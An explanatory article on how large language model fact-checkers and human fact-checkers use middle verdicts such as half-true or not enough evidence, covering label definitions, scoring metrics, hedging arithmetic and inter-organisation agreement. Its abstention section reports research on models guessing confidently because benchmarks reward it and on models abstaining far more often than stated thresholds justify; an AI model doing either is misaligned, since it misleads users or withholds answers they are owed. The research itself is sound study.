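# True, false or half-true: three-way verdicts in fact-checking by language models

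## What a middle verdict can mean

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge factual claims, such as a politician's statement about unemployment or a viral post about a vaccine. Many recent systems use a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt, as the judge. An LLM judge receives a claim, sometimes with evidence such as news articles or search results, and returns a verdict, which is one label from a fixed list called the label set. The simplest label set contains only true and false. Many others add one or more middle labels, meaning any verdict other than plain true or false, such as half-true, mixed, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence.

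Researchers mostly test LLM judges by comparing their verdicts with those of human fact-checkers or annotators. When there are only two labels, a mismatch is easy to interpret because one judge chose "true" and the other chose "false". With a middle label, two judges can agree on every fact of a case and still return different verdicts, or they can return the same verdict for unrelated reasons.

### Four situations behind one label

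Suppose a mayor boasts about the city hospital, and the boast comes in four versions.

- "The hospital hired 100 nurses last year and waiting times fell." The hospital did hire 100 nurses, but waiting times rose. Part of the claim is accurate and part is not.
- "The hospital hired 100 nurses last year." It did, and 140 nurses left in the same year. Every word is accurate, but listeners will wrongly conclude that the staff grew.
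- "Waiting times fell last year." The hospital's own log shows a fall, while a careful university survey of patients shows a rise. Good evidence conflicts.
- "The hospital makes fewer medication errors than any other in the region." No other hospital publishes its figures. The evidence is missing.

"Half-true" or "mixed" suits the boast about nurses and waiting times and the boast about nurses alone, because the claims themselves are flawed and fall between plain falsehood and plain truth. The same verdict is tempting for the other boasts, but it fits them less well. Waiting times either fell or did not, so the boast about them alone is either true or false, and only the evidence is split. The boast about medication errors may be true, and anyone who obtained the other hospitals' figures could settle it. A middle label there describes the judge's knowledge and leaves open how accurate the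 mayor was.

Philosophers make a similar distinction between kinds of partial truth. Haack (2011), in *The Whole Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, says "partially true" can mean either "true in part" or "part of the truth". Égré, in a conference talk, *Two Kinds of Partial Truth*, adds that a statement might also be true to a degree. A surface can be partly blue because one patch is fully blue, or because all of it is blue-green. A mayor's claim that the hospital hired 100 nurses, when it hired 96, is closer to the blue-green case, and splitting the sentence into pieces will not isolate the error.

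Automated fact-checking software often splits a long claim into short statements, checks each one and combines the results. This method works for the boast about nurses and waiting times, but it fails on the boast about nurses alone, because the only statement in it passes. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, soundness is a semantic property, while misleadingness is a pragmatic one that depends on what a reader infers, which can go beyond what the words assert. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a statement that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a 2023 e-census, which omits that the government will supply them. Under that paper's definition, a statement is a half-truth only if the speaker omitted the detail intentionally. A judge with a claim and a few articles can seldom establish intent, and most definitions of half-true don't require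 it.

Omissions of this kind are common. For *CoVer*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. The most common reasons for calling a post misleading were missing context (22,615 instances) and factual errors (20,918).

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish two things that are both called conflict. In the first, documents contradict each other on the same fact, as the hospital log and the patient survey do. In the second, parts of a claim receive different verdicts. Their example is a post asserting that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. The evidence may support the rise but refute the causal link. The post would then be partly right and partly wrong, like the boast about nurses and waiting times, even if no sources disagree.

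Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, points out that a system can in principle repair missing evidence by retrieving more, whereas a judge that has both support and refutation isn't missing any. This distinction holds for any fixed body of evidence, though a further document could resolve the conflict, for example by showing that the university surveyed only one ward. "Not enough" also refers to a fixed body of evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, argue that the label belongs to the pair of claim and evidence, not to the claim alone, so the same sentence can be "not enough evidence" given one set of documents and "supported" given another.

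### Label sets side by side

No commonly used label set has a separate label for each of the mayor's four boasts. The table shows the verdict that best fits each boast under four well-known sets.

| The mayor's claim | True / false | True / half-true / false | Supported / refuted / not enough evidence | PolitiFact's six ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nurses hired and waits fell (waits rose) | False, read strictly | Half-true | Refuted, read strictly | Usually a rating between true and false |
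| 100 nurses hired (140 left) | True, read literally | Half-true | Supported, read literally | Mostly true to mostly false, by weight of the omission |
| Waits fell (good sources disagree) | No fitting label | No fitting label | Not enough evidence, as the nearest fit | No fitting rating |
| Fewest medication errors (no figures) | No fitting label | No fitting label | Not enough evidence | No fitting rating; burden of proof favours false |

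The middle labels in the two three-label sets have nearly opposite meanings, though the sets look interchangeable. "Half-true" is for flawed claims, while "not enough evidence" is for claims that nobody can settle. The outer labels differ too. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) recommends "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false" for systems that rely on evidence, because such systems often do not assess whether the evidence is sound.

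PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, publishes the best-known graded scale. Its *About the Texas Truth-O-Meter* defines six ratings: true (accurate, with nothing significant missing), mostly true (accurate but needs clarification), half true (right in part, but missing "important details" or misleading about the context), mostly false (some truth in it, but no account of "critical facts"), false (not accurate), and "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous). The definitions of the three ratings between true and false all include omission in some form, so these ratings differ in how much the omission matters.

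The definition of half true has changed. *Behind the Meter* (Adair, 2007) defined it as a statement that "is accurate but leaves out important details". By the time of *Principles of PolitiFact Florida and the Truth-O-Meter* (Adair, 2011), "accurate" had become "partially accurate". The older definition fits only the boast about nurses, while the newer one also covers claims that are partly wrong. A dataset that spans those years may include verdicts based on both definitions under the same label.

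PolitiFact has no rating for missing evidence, and Adair places the burden of proof on the person who makes the claim. A mayor who cannot back up the boast about medication errors may therefore be rated near false. Other judges follow the reverse rule. Under the prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by an LLM, the judge must answer "insufficient" whenever the evidence does not mention the subject, and "refuted" only when a positive statement in the evidence contradicts the claim. The annotation guide of *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real claims with web evidence, has a similar rule. A fact-checker who follows PolitiFact and a judge that follows either of these rules could therefore give the mayor's claim different verdicts even if they agree on the facts about the hospital.

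Even the phrase "not enough information" varies in meaning. *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023), a survey, finds that in one dataset it means that no candidate document bears on the claim, while in others it means that relevant research exists but reports the question as open. The system described in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses the label in other cases too. Its judge can answer "conflicting evidence", but on datasets with three labels the program converts that verdict into "not enough information". The program also substitutes this label when a verdict fails an automatic check, for example when the judge answers "supported" without reporting that the evidence covers the whole claim. After a failed check, the label means that the system declines to say whether the claim is true or false, and the reason may be a gap in the judge's reply rather than in the evidence.

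Researchers often reduce these differences by collapsing labels, which means merging them into a smaller set, but they differ on whether middle verdicts should count as true or false. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, count half-true as true in their two-label test. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) counts "mixture" as false, on the ground that a statement with true and false elements is inaccurate overall, and also counts "unproven" as false. In the PolitiFact data of Sahitaj and colleagues, 19.8% of about 17,900 claims are half-true. Counting these as true makes 52.7% of all the claims true, while counting them as false would leave 32.9%.

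### Scores and agreement on three labels

The human verdict that researchers use to score a judge is the reference label. It is a standard of comparison, and it can be wrong. A confusion matrix counts how often each reference label meets each verdict. Take an invented test of 100 claims:

| Reference label | Judge: true | Judge: half-true | Judge: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
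| Half-true | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| False | 4 | 12 | 44 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The matches are on the diagonal, 12 + 10 + 44, so the judge's accuracy is 66%. The middle column shows that the judge answers half-true 30 times and is right 10 times, a pattern that the overall accuracy doesn't show.

A label's base rate is its share of the reference labels, here 20% true, 20% half-true and 60% false. A program that answered false to every claim would score 60%. Real collections can be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues test verdicts under conflicting notes on a set of 33,686 Community Notes posts, of which 27,445 have the reference label refuted, a base rate of 81%.

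Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a program can't score well by always answering false. The F1 score for a label is twice the number of correct verdicts with that label, divided by the sum of the number of times the judge used it and the number of times it occurs in the reference. In the example, F1 is 24/40 = 0.60 for true, 20/50 = 0.40 for half-true and 88/110 = 0.80 for false, which gives a macro F1 of 0.60. The program that always answers false gets 0.75 on false and zero on the other labels, for a macro F1 of 0.25.

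Every label has equal weight in that average, however rare it is, but the score still depends on how common each label is among the claims. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains that the formula for each label depends on how often the judge uses it, which depends on the mix of claims. If the example had 120 false claims instead of 60, and the judge treated them in the same proportions as before, macro F1 would fall from 0.60 to 0.56. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that some researchers use a second formula under the same name, which averages precision (how often a verdict is right when the judge gives it) and recall (how many claims with a given reference label the judge finds) across labels before combining them. The second formula gives 0.61 on the example, but the gap can be larger on other data. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025),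 in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, also let models abstain by offering "not enough information" beside PolitiFact's six ratings. They had to leave this option out of the macro F1 average because no PolitiFact claim has it as a reference label.

Two raters will sometimes match by luck, and chance-corrected agreement adjusts for this. Cohen's kappa estimates how often this happens from how often each rater uses each label. In the example, the expected chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 for true, 0.3 × 0.2 for half-true and 0.5 × 0.6 for false, or 0.40 in total. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.66 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.43. The correction can be large. Two annotators in the study by Qiu and colleagues agreed on 94.4% of labels, yet kappa was 0.732, which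 implies that chance would have produced about 79% agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The judge and the reference disagree on 34% of the claims. Their 200 combined labels are 40 true, 50 half-true and 110 false, so two labels drawn at random differ 59.8% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.34/0.598 = 0.43.

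Alpha can also weight disagreements by their distance. One way is to place true, half-true and false at equal steps on a line and square the gaps, so that confusing true with false counts four times as much as confusing either with half-true. Alpha then rises to 0.64, because only 4 of the 34 disagreements are between true and false. Giving partial credit for near misses is reasonable when half-true means partly accurate. If the middle label meant not enough evidence, alpha could still be calculated this way, but it would mean very little, because a lack of evidence does not put a claim halfway between true and false.

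Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often its verdicts are right. Suppose the judge in the example attaches 66% confidence to every verdict. It looks perfectly calibrated overall, since 66 of its 100 verdicts are right, but 60% of its "true" verdicts are right, 88% of its "false" verdicts and 33% of its "half-true" verdicts. A single confident mistake is weak evidence of poor calibration. Xu reports that a panel of LLM judges answered "refutes", with a mean confidence of 0.96, to the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The reference label was conflicting evidence, because the claim fails for healthy people but the evidence included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A well-calibrated judge would still be wrong on about 4 in every 100 verdicts given at that confidence, so testing calibration takes many verdicts,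 including enough with a middle label to check those separately.

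## A worked claim: why a third option changes the answer

The hospital's log supports the mayor's claim that hospital waiting times fell last year, but the patient survey contradicts it. A judge limited to true or false might call the claim true. If half-true is added as an option, the same judge might switch to it without having read anything new. One possible reason is that its overall assessment of the claim falls between true and false, which is what half-true describes. Another is that it cannot tell which source is right, and half-true is never far from the correct verdict. A little arithmetic makes both explanations precise and shows where they differ.

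### Cuts on a hidden score

Suppose a judge reduces the evidence about a claim to one number, which is above zero if the claim looks more true than false. Rephrasing the prompt or reordering the documents can change the number a little. Call the stable part of the number the claim's score and the variation noise. Suppose the waiting-time claim has a score of 0.3, because the log looks slightly more reliable than the survey, and the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

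A true/false judge needs one cut on this scale. If the cut is at 0, the judge answers true whenever the noise is above -0.3, which happens 62% of the time. A judge with three labels needs two cuts, say at -0.5 and 0.5. It answers true only when the noise is above 0.2, which happens 42% of the time, and false when the noise is below -0.8, which happens 21% of the time. The remaining 37% of the time, the reading falls between the cuts and the judge answers half-true.

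The share of "true" verdicts has dropped from 62% to 42%, although the evidence is the same. About 20 points of the half-true verdicts come from readings that the true/false judge would call true, and 17 from readings that it would call false. The position of the cuts matters as much as their number. With cuts at -1 and 1, the judge would call the same claim half-true 66% of the time. A prompt that only lists the three labels doesn't set these positions, so two judges with identical impressions of every claim could use half-true at very different rates.

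This model can be tested. If half-true is only a range on a single scale, a judge should rarely call a claim true when given three options but false when given two, because any reading above 0.5 is also above 0. If the reading is exactly the same both times, this should never happen.

A judge with fresh noise in each reading will sometimes contradict itself even when the labels stay the same. Suppose that the scores of a large collection of claims also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge that answers the true/false question twice will then reverse 33% of its first "true" verdicts. If it uses the three-way scale first and then answers the true/false question, it will reverse 29% of its "true" verdicts, because "true" requires a higher score on the three-way scale. Reversals are common in both cases, so a raw count of them proves little. A fair test compares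 reversals across label sets with reversals when the judge answers the true/false question again. If changing the label set produces more reversals than repeating the question does, the half-true option has some effect other than taking claims from the middle of the scale.

The model's score is also ambiguous. A claim could score 0.3 because it is mostly accurate with one error, or because it is either entirely true or entirely false and the evidence slightly supports it. To separate these cases, the judge has to give a probability for each label.

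### Half-true as the cheapest mistake

Now suppose the judge gives the waiting-time claim a 45% chance of being true, a 45% chance of being false and a 10% chance of being half-true, perhaps because waits fell in the emergency department and rose everywhere else. The best verdict depends on the scoring method.

If only an exact match with the reference label counts, true and false each have a 45% chance of earning the point and half-true has a 10% chance. The judge should therefore pick either true or false.

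Now suppose that mistakes cost more the further they are from the reference label. False, half-true and true stand one step apart, and each step costs 1. The expected costs are:

- half-true: 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.90
- true: 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.00
- false: 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.00

The judge should answer half-true, although it considers half-true the least likely of the three labels.

This result extends beyond the chosen numbers. Let T, H and F be the probabilities of true, half-true and false, which add up to 1. Under distance penalties, the expected penalty is T + F for answering half-true and H + 2F for answering true. Half-true therefore has a lower expected penalty than true when T + F < H + 2F, which simplifies to T < H + F. Since H + F = 1 − T, this means T must be below one half. By the same steps, half-true has a lower expected penalty than false when F is below one half.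 Half-true is therefore the best verdict whenever neither T nor F exceeds one half, with a tie if either is exactly one half. H matters only because it determines how much probability is left for T and F. With probabilities of 49.5%, 1% and 49.5%, half-true still has the lowest expected penalty, at 0.99 compared with 1.00 for true or false.

Steeper penalties further widen the range of beliefs for which "half-true" is the best verdict. If the penalty is the square of the distance, as in the weighted version of Krippendorff's alpha, confusing true with false carries a penalty of 4. When H is close to zero, a judge should choose "true" only if it is at least about 75% sure the claim is true. The table shows the best verdict for several sets of beliefs.

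| Probability of true / half-true / false | Exact match | Distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% / 10% / 45% | True or false | Half-true | Half-true |
| 40% / 35% / 25% | True | Half-true | Half-true |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | True | True | Half-true |
| 85% / 10% / 5% | True | True | True |
| 5% / 90% / 5% | Half-true | Half-true | Half-true |

The judge in the last row assigns 90% probability to half-true. It could be judging the mayor's boast about nurses and waiting times after finding good evidence against the second half of it. Under distance penalties, it returns the same verdict as the judge in the first row, which can't determine whether the claim is flawed.

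Scoring by exact match would expose the difference, because the 90% judge would keep its verdict while the 45/10/45 judge would switch to true or false. Asking the judges for their probabilities would also expose it, if they had a reason to report them accurately.

### When it pays to abstain

Half-true is an imperfect hedge because its penalty depends on the correct verdict, whereas the penalty for abstaining can be fixed. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right one and c for abstaining. A judge whose best verdict has probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p if it answers, so it should abstain when p is below 1 − c. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of cut-off to Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should reject a case.

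Exam scoring leads to the same rule. If a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With a penalty of 1, the 45/10/45 judge would lose 0.10 points on average by answering "true" or "false", so it should abstain. The judge that is 90% sure of half-true would gain 0.60 points on average even with a penalty of 3, so it should answer.

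An abstention option can thus separate two judges that would otherwise both answer half-true. This also holds under distance penalties, where the unsure judge abstains if the penalty for abstaining is below 0.90, and the 90% judge abstains only if it is below 0.10.

Most tests of language models set L to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. They compare models to students in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. A model that guesses when it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that always admits it is unsure, because some guesses will be right and the admissions earn nothing. The proof requires only that an abstention always scores zero and that at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine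 graded answers as either right or wrong, and only one could give partial credit for "I don't know".

Leaderboard scores affect how models behave because companies choose training data, methods and finished models partly by those scores. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the pressure with a simple precaution, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a team that looked only at accuracy would reject it, even though it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when errors carried a 1-point penalty.

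Studies of training rewards give more direct evidence that grading affects guessing. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common scheme with the same structure as the exam rule: a correct answer earns a positive reward, abstaining earns a neutral one, and an error incurs a fixed penalty, whose size sets the threshold for answering. The experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that incentives can reduce guessing, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from benchmarks.

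The argument assumes that abstaining never earns a point, which is only sometimes true in fact-checking. It is true of the test by DeVerna and colleagues, where "not enough information" is never the reference label. It is false of AVeriTeC, where "not enough evidence" is the reference label for some claims, so exact matching rewards choosing it whenever it is the most probable label. Half-true on a PolitiFact-style scale is also an ordinary answer that can be right or wrong. Right-or-wrong grading therefore gives an unsure judge no reason to retreat to half-true, and in the 45/10/45 case it gives a reason not to. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, report that an untrained moderator in an earlier debate system did retreat to the middle. Such a retreat must have another cause, possibly a penalty that grows with distance from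 the correct verdict. Kalai and colleagues do not cover that case in their 2025 paper, and they acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores how large an error is.

### Do language models choose this way?

Everything so far assumes that a judge has reasonably stable probabilities, that it uses them to choose a verdict, and that they stay the same when the label set changes. It also assumes a penalty, which prompts for LLM judges seldom mention. The judge would have to have learned the penalty in training, and researchers can only infer it from verdicts. Most of the relevant experiments use quiz or logic questions rather than political claims, and their results are mixed.

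Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide the best support in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, recorded each model's confidence in its answers, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternatives they tested, such as the topic of the question. Inside one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also added a pattern of activity that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence answers. The model abstained less when they boosted this confidence signal and more when they suppressed it, as a judge with a cut on a hidden score would. However, in the second round they told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one, and advised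 them to play safe, so the position of the cut may depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

Models are much worse at choosing the confidence cutoff that a stated penalty requires. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 how abstentions would be scored. The models correctly abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Models can also abstain too often. Moon notes that in the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructions set the threshold at 10%. A model that picks the most likely of four options should be at least 25% confident, so under the rule it would never have abstained.

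Moon's own results are harder to fit to the account. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding a one-line instruction to reply only with the answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but it also fell without the instruction, by 5.5 points.

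Some models also declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which no fixed set of beliefs can justify. This happened on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model. Even when the prompt stated the probability that the answer was correct, the models barely responded to the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly).

The models had usable information about their own accuracy but made little use of it when deciding whether to answer. When Moon used a program to make that decision by comparing the models' recalibrated confidence with the threshold, the program answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50% and 4% at 90%. Larger models may be better at acting on their confidence, but two models with 14 billion parameters that responded fairly well to a stated probability still hardly changed how often they abstained on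 their own answers.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a third label more directly in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three commercial models logic problems whose correct answer was always true or false, then added "Unknown" to the options. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. One model's output described using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

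When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. Ling and colleagues read this as a bias, because the models could do better than chance on problems they had declined, but the 66% alone doesn't show that. A judge that answers only when it is at least 75% sure would also abstain on problems where its accuracy is better than chance but too low to risk a penalty.

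Other figures in the same study are stronger evidence against a simple confidence threshold. GPT-5.4-nano solved 84% of the problems in one true/false set without the extra option, and chose "Unknown" on 22% once it was available. On a multiple-choice set it solved 51% but chose "Unknown" on only 6%. If low confidence alone explained abstention, the model should have abstained more often on the harder set.

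The assumption that beliefs are stable may be the weak point here. When a logic problem offers only true and false, a solver can infer that one of them must follow from the premises. Adding "Unknown" removes that guarantee, so the solver can reasonably become less sure of both. Adding a fifth option to a multiple-choice question about a fact removes much less information. Fact-checking is closer to the logic problems. A judge that finds no support for the mayor's claim about medication errors may settle on false if the only alternative is true. Once "not enough evidence" is available, the same search result supports that label instead. The new option changes what the evidence implies about each verdict, and neither a second cut nor a penalty accounts for that change.

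## How consistently human fact-checkers use half-true

Comparing an LLM judge with PolitiFact makes sense only if another careful fact-checker would usually choose the same ratings as PolitiFact. Several research groups have tested this by comparing fact-checking organisations, and they found good agreement on outright falsehoods but much weaker agreement on half-truths.

### How PolitiFact chooses a rating

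According to Adair's *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013), a PolitiFact writer researches a claim and drafts an article with a recommended rating. An editor works on the draft, and then a panel of at least three editors decides the rating. Adair says two reviewers were sometimes enough in the site's first weeks in 2007. The panel, which staff call the "star chamber", decides by majority, as PolitiFact explained to readers at a public event. PolitiFact's editor told the American Press Institute that the three panel members sometimes disagree about whether a claim is half true or mostly true.

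Voting makes ratings more consistent, but it helps least with borderline claims. Suppose each editor, judging alone, would call a claim false 90% of the time and mostly false otherwise. Two separate panels of three would then give the claim the same rating 95% of the time, compared with 82% for two single editors. If each editor would instead call the claim half true 60% of the time and mostly true otherwise, two panels would agree 54% of the time, compared with 52% for two single editors. Real editors discuss a claim before they vote, so the actual figures will differ. PolitiFact publishes the winning rating but not the vote, so readers can't tell whether a half-true rating was unanimous or won by two votes to one.

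PolitiFact's definitions easily allow such splits, because the ratings between true and false differ mainly in how much an omission matters. The mayor's boast that the hospital hired 100 nurses needs only a small clarification if 5 nurses left in the same year. If 140 left, the staff shrank, which suggests a rating of mostly false. If 90 left, the staff grew by only 10, and an editor could defend mostly true, half true or mostly false. PolitiFact doesn't specify when the "important details" missing from a half-true statement become the "critical facts" missing from a mostly false one.

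Claims with several parts raise a similar problem. PolitiFact examines the parts and rates the claim's overall accuracy, but has no fixed weights for each part. Editors also consider the point the speaker was trying to make. When the mayor is right about the nurses and wrong about waiting times, the rating may depend on which half an editor takes as the main point.

### The dispute over method

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) object that fact-checkers have no sound method for selecting claims, treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained one, and rate predictions about events that have not happened yet. They attribute these practices to a mistaken belief that political facts are unambiguous, which leads fact-checkers to treat disagreements over interpretation as falsehoods. If they are right, half-true records an editor's opinion about which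 facts matter rather than how much of a claim is accurate, and politicians often disagree about which facts matter.

Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler took examples from news outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, generalised too far from them, and never counted how often the bad practices occur. She also presented data showing that the main fact-checking organisations usually reach the same conclusion about the same political advertisements. A table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 97 claims from 2012 advertisements that at least two of three organisations (FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker) had checked. Agreement ranged from 95% to 100% depending on the combination of organisations, which works out at about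 two disagreements in all.

These figures are evidence that verdicts are not arbitrary, but we can learn little from them about half-true. Amazeen treated all gradations of inaccuracy as the same, a choice she explained to Poynter (2017), a journalism institute. Two organisations would therefore count as agreeing even if one called a claim slightly misleading and the other called it a blatant falsehood.

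The choice of claims also makes high agreement easier. FactCheck.org usually stops work on a claim that appears to be true, as Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) note in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*. If two organisations each independently called 95% of claims inaccurate, they would agree about 90% of the time by chance. Even agreement well above chance would not fully answer Uscinski and Butler, because organisations that share a bad method can reach the same bad verdict.

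### What counts as agreement

Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Fact-checking polarized politics*. They compared the same three organisations' conclusions on the reality of climate change, the influence of racism and the consequences of the national debt. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues' summary in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), the organisations agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. Broad subjects are a harsh test of consistency, though, because two organisations may reach different conclusions about the national debt by checking different statements about it.

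In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared how PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* rated individual statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Her sample, described in Lee and colleagues' *Matching claims appendix* (2023), contained 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*, published between September 2013 and November 2016. Two raters matched the statements by hand and found that both organisations had checked only about one in ten.

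The two organisations gave the same rating to 49 of 77 shared claims, or 64%, on a five-point scale, according to a summary by the advocacy outlet The Washington Stand. Cohen's kappa was 0.47, implying about 31% agreement by chance alone. Lim found that the organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the half-true and mostly false range. In a 2017 working version, where kappa was 0.52, she called this much too low for social scientific coding, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017).

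PolitiFact's editor told Poynter that Lim had matched the two rating scales too rigidly. The complaint is partly fair, because an exact-match score counts half-true against mostly true as a complete disagreement. But counting neighbouring ratings as agreement can make a scale look far more reliable than it is. Two people choosing at random from five equally likely ratings will match exactly 20% of the time and be within one step of each other 52% of the time. A score that counts neighbouring ratings as agreement therefore needs its own correction for chance.

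Lee and colleagues looked at many more claims, collecting 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes, which investigates rumours as well as politics, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program compared the wording of the claims and matched 749 from Snopes (6.4%) with at least one from PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of these (69.6%).

Merging true with mostly true, and false with mostly false, raised agreement only to 74.2%. The merger resolved 35 of the 228 disagreements. Lee and colleagues then read all 228 and sorted them by cause:

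- 98 arose because Snopes has extra labels, such as "miscaptioned" and "satire".
- 59 arose because the sites focused on different aspects of the claim.
- 57 involved similar claims with different key facts, such as whether five people or one person died in the Capitol riot of January 2021.
- 13 arose because Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact called it false.
- 1 was, in the researchers' judgement, a real contradiction.

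They conclude that the two sites agree closely based on the single contradiction. The result depends heavily on which of the other causes a reader excuses, as these calculations from their counts show.

| Way of counting | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Exact rating, all 749 claims | 69.6% |
| Exact rating, without the 57 mismatched claims | 75.3% |
| Exact rating, also without the 98 that involve Snopes's extra labels | 87.7% |
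| Only a real contradiction counts as disagreement | 99.9% |

Leaving out the 57 mismatched claims is reasonable, since the sites were not rating the same thing. However, Lee and colleagues inspected only the disagreements, so some of the 521 apparent agreements may also be mismatches that happened to receive the same rating.

The 59 differences of focus are harder to excuse. Snopes rated as false the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise. PolitiFact rated a similar claim mostly false, because members' office budgets had risen even though their salaries had not. Both sites knew the same facts but disagreed about whether the budgets gave the claim an element of truth. Choosing between half-true and the ratings next to it requires the same kind of judgment, and a model scored on exact ratings would lose a point for such a disagreement.

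The disagreements over the 13 unproven claims reflect differences in the rating systems as well as timing, the cause Lee and colleagues give. In April 2021 Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it false, while citing Snopes's finding that it was unproven at that time. PolitiFact has no "unproven" rating and puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so the two sites could have reached different verdicts even on the same day.

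The one contradiction came from different readings of a single word. In a 2014 column, the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. A later claim was that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated it mostly false. Neither site used its middle rating. A researcher who reduces the labels to true and false would turn this difference of interpretation into a flat contradiction.

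### Which claims get compared

All these comparisons cover only claims that both organisations chose to check, and half-truths may be less likely to be among them. Markowitz and colleagues took 513 statements by Donald Trump as president that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, then looked for them in the *Washington Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading Trump statements. The database included 79% to 80% of the statements from each of PolitiFact's three lowest categories, but only 44 of the 68 half-truths (65%).

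Some of those missing half-truths may be statements on which the Post and PolitiFact disagreed. The Post's Fact Checker gives "Pinocchios" for dishonesty, from one for shading the facts to four for whoppers, and the database contained only statements that received at least two. A statement could be missing because nobody at the Post checked it, or because the Post thought it less misleading than PolitiFact did. A comparison of shared claims leaves out both kinds of statement.

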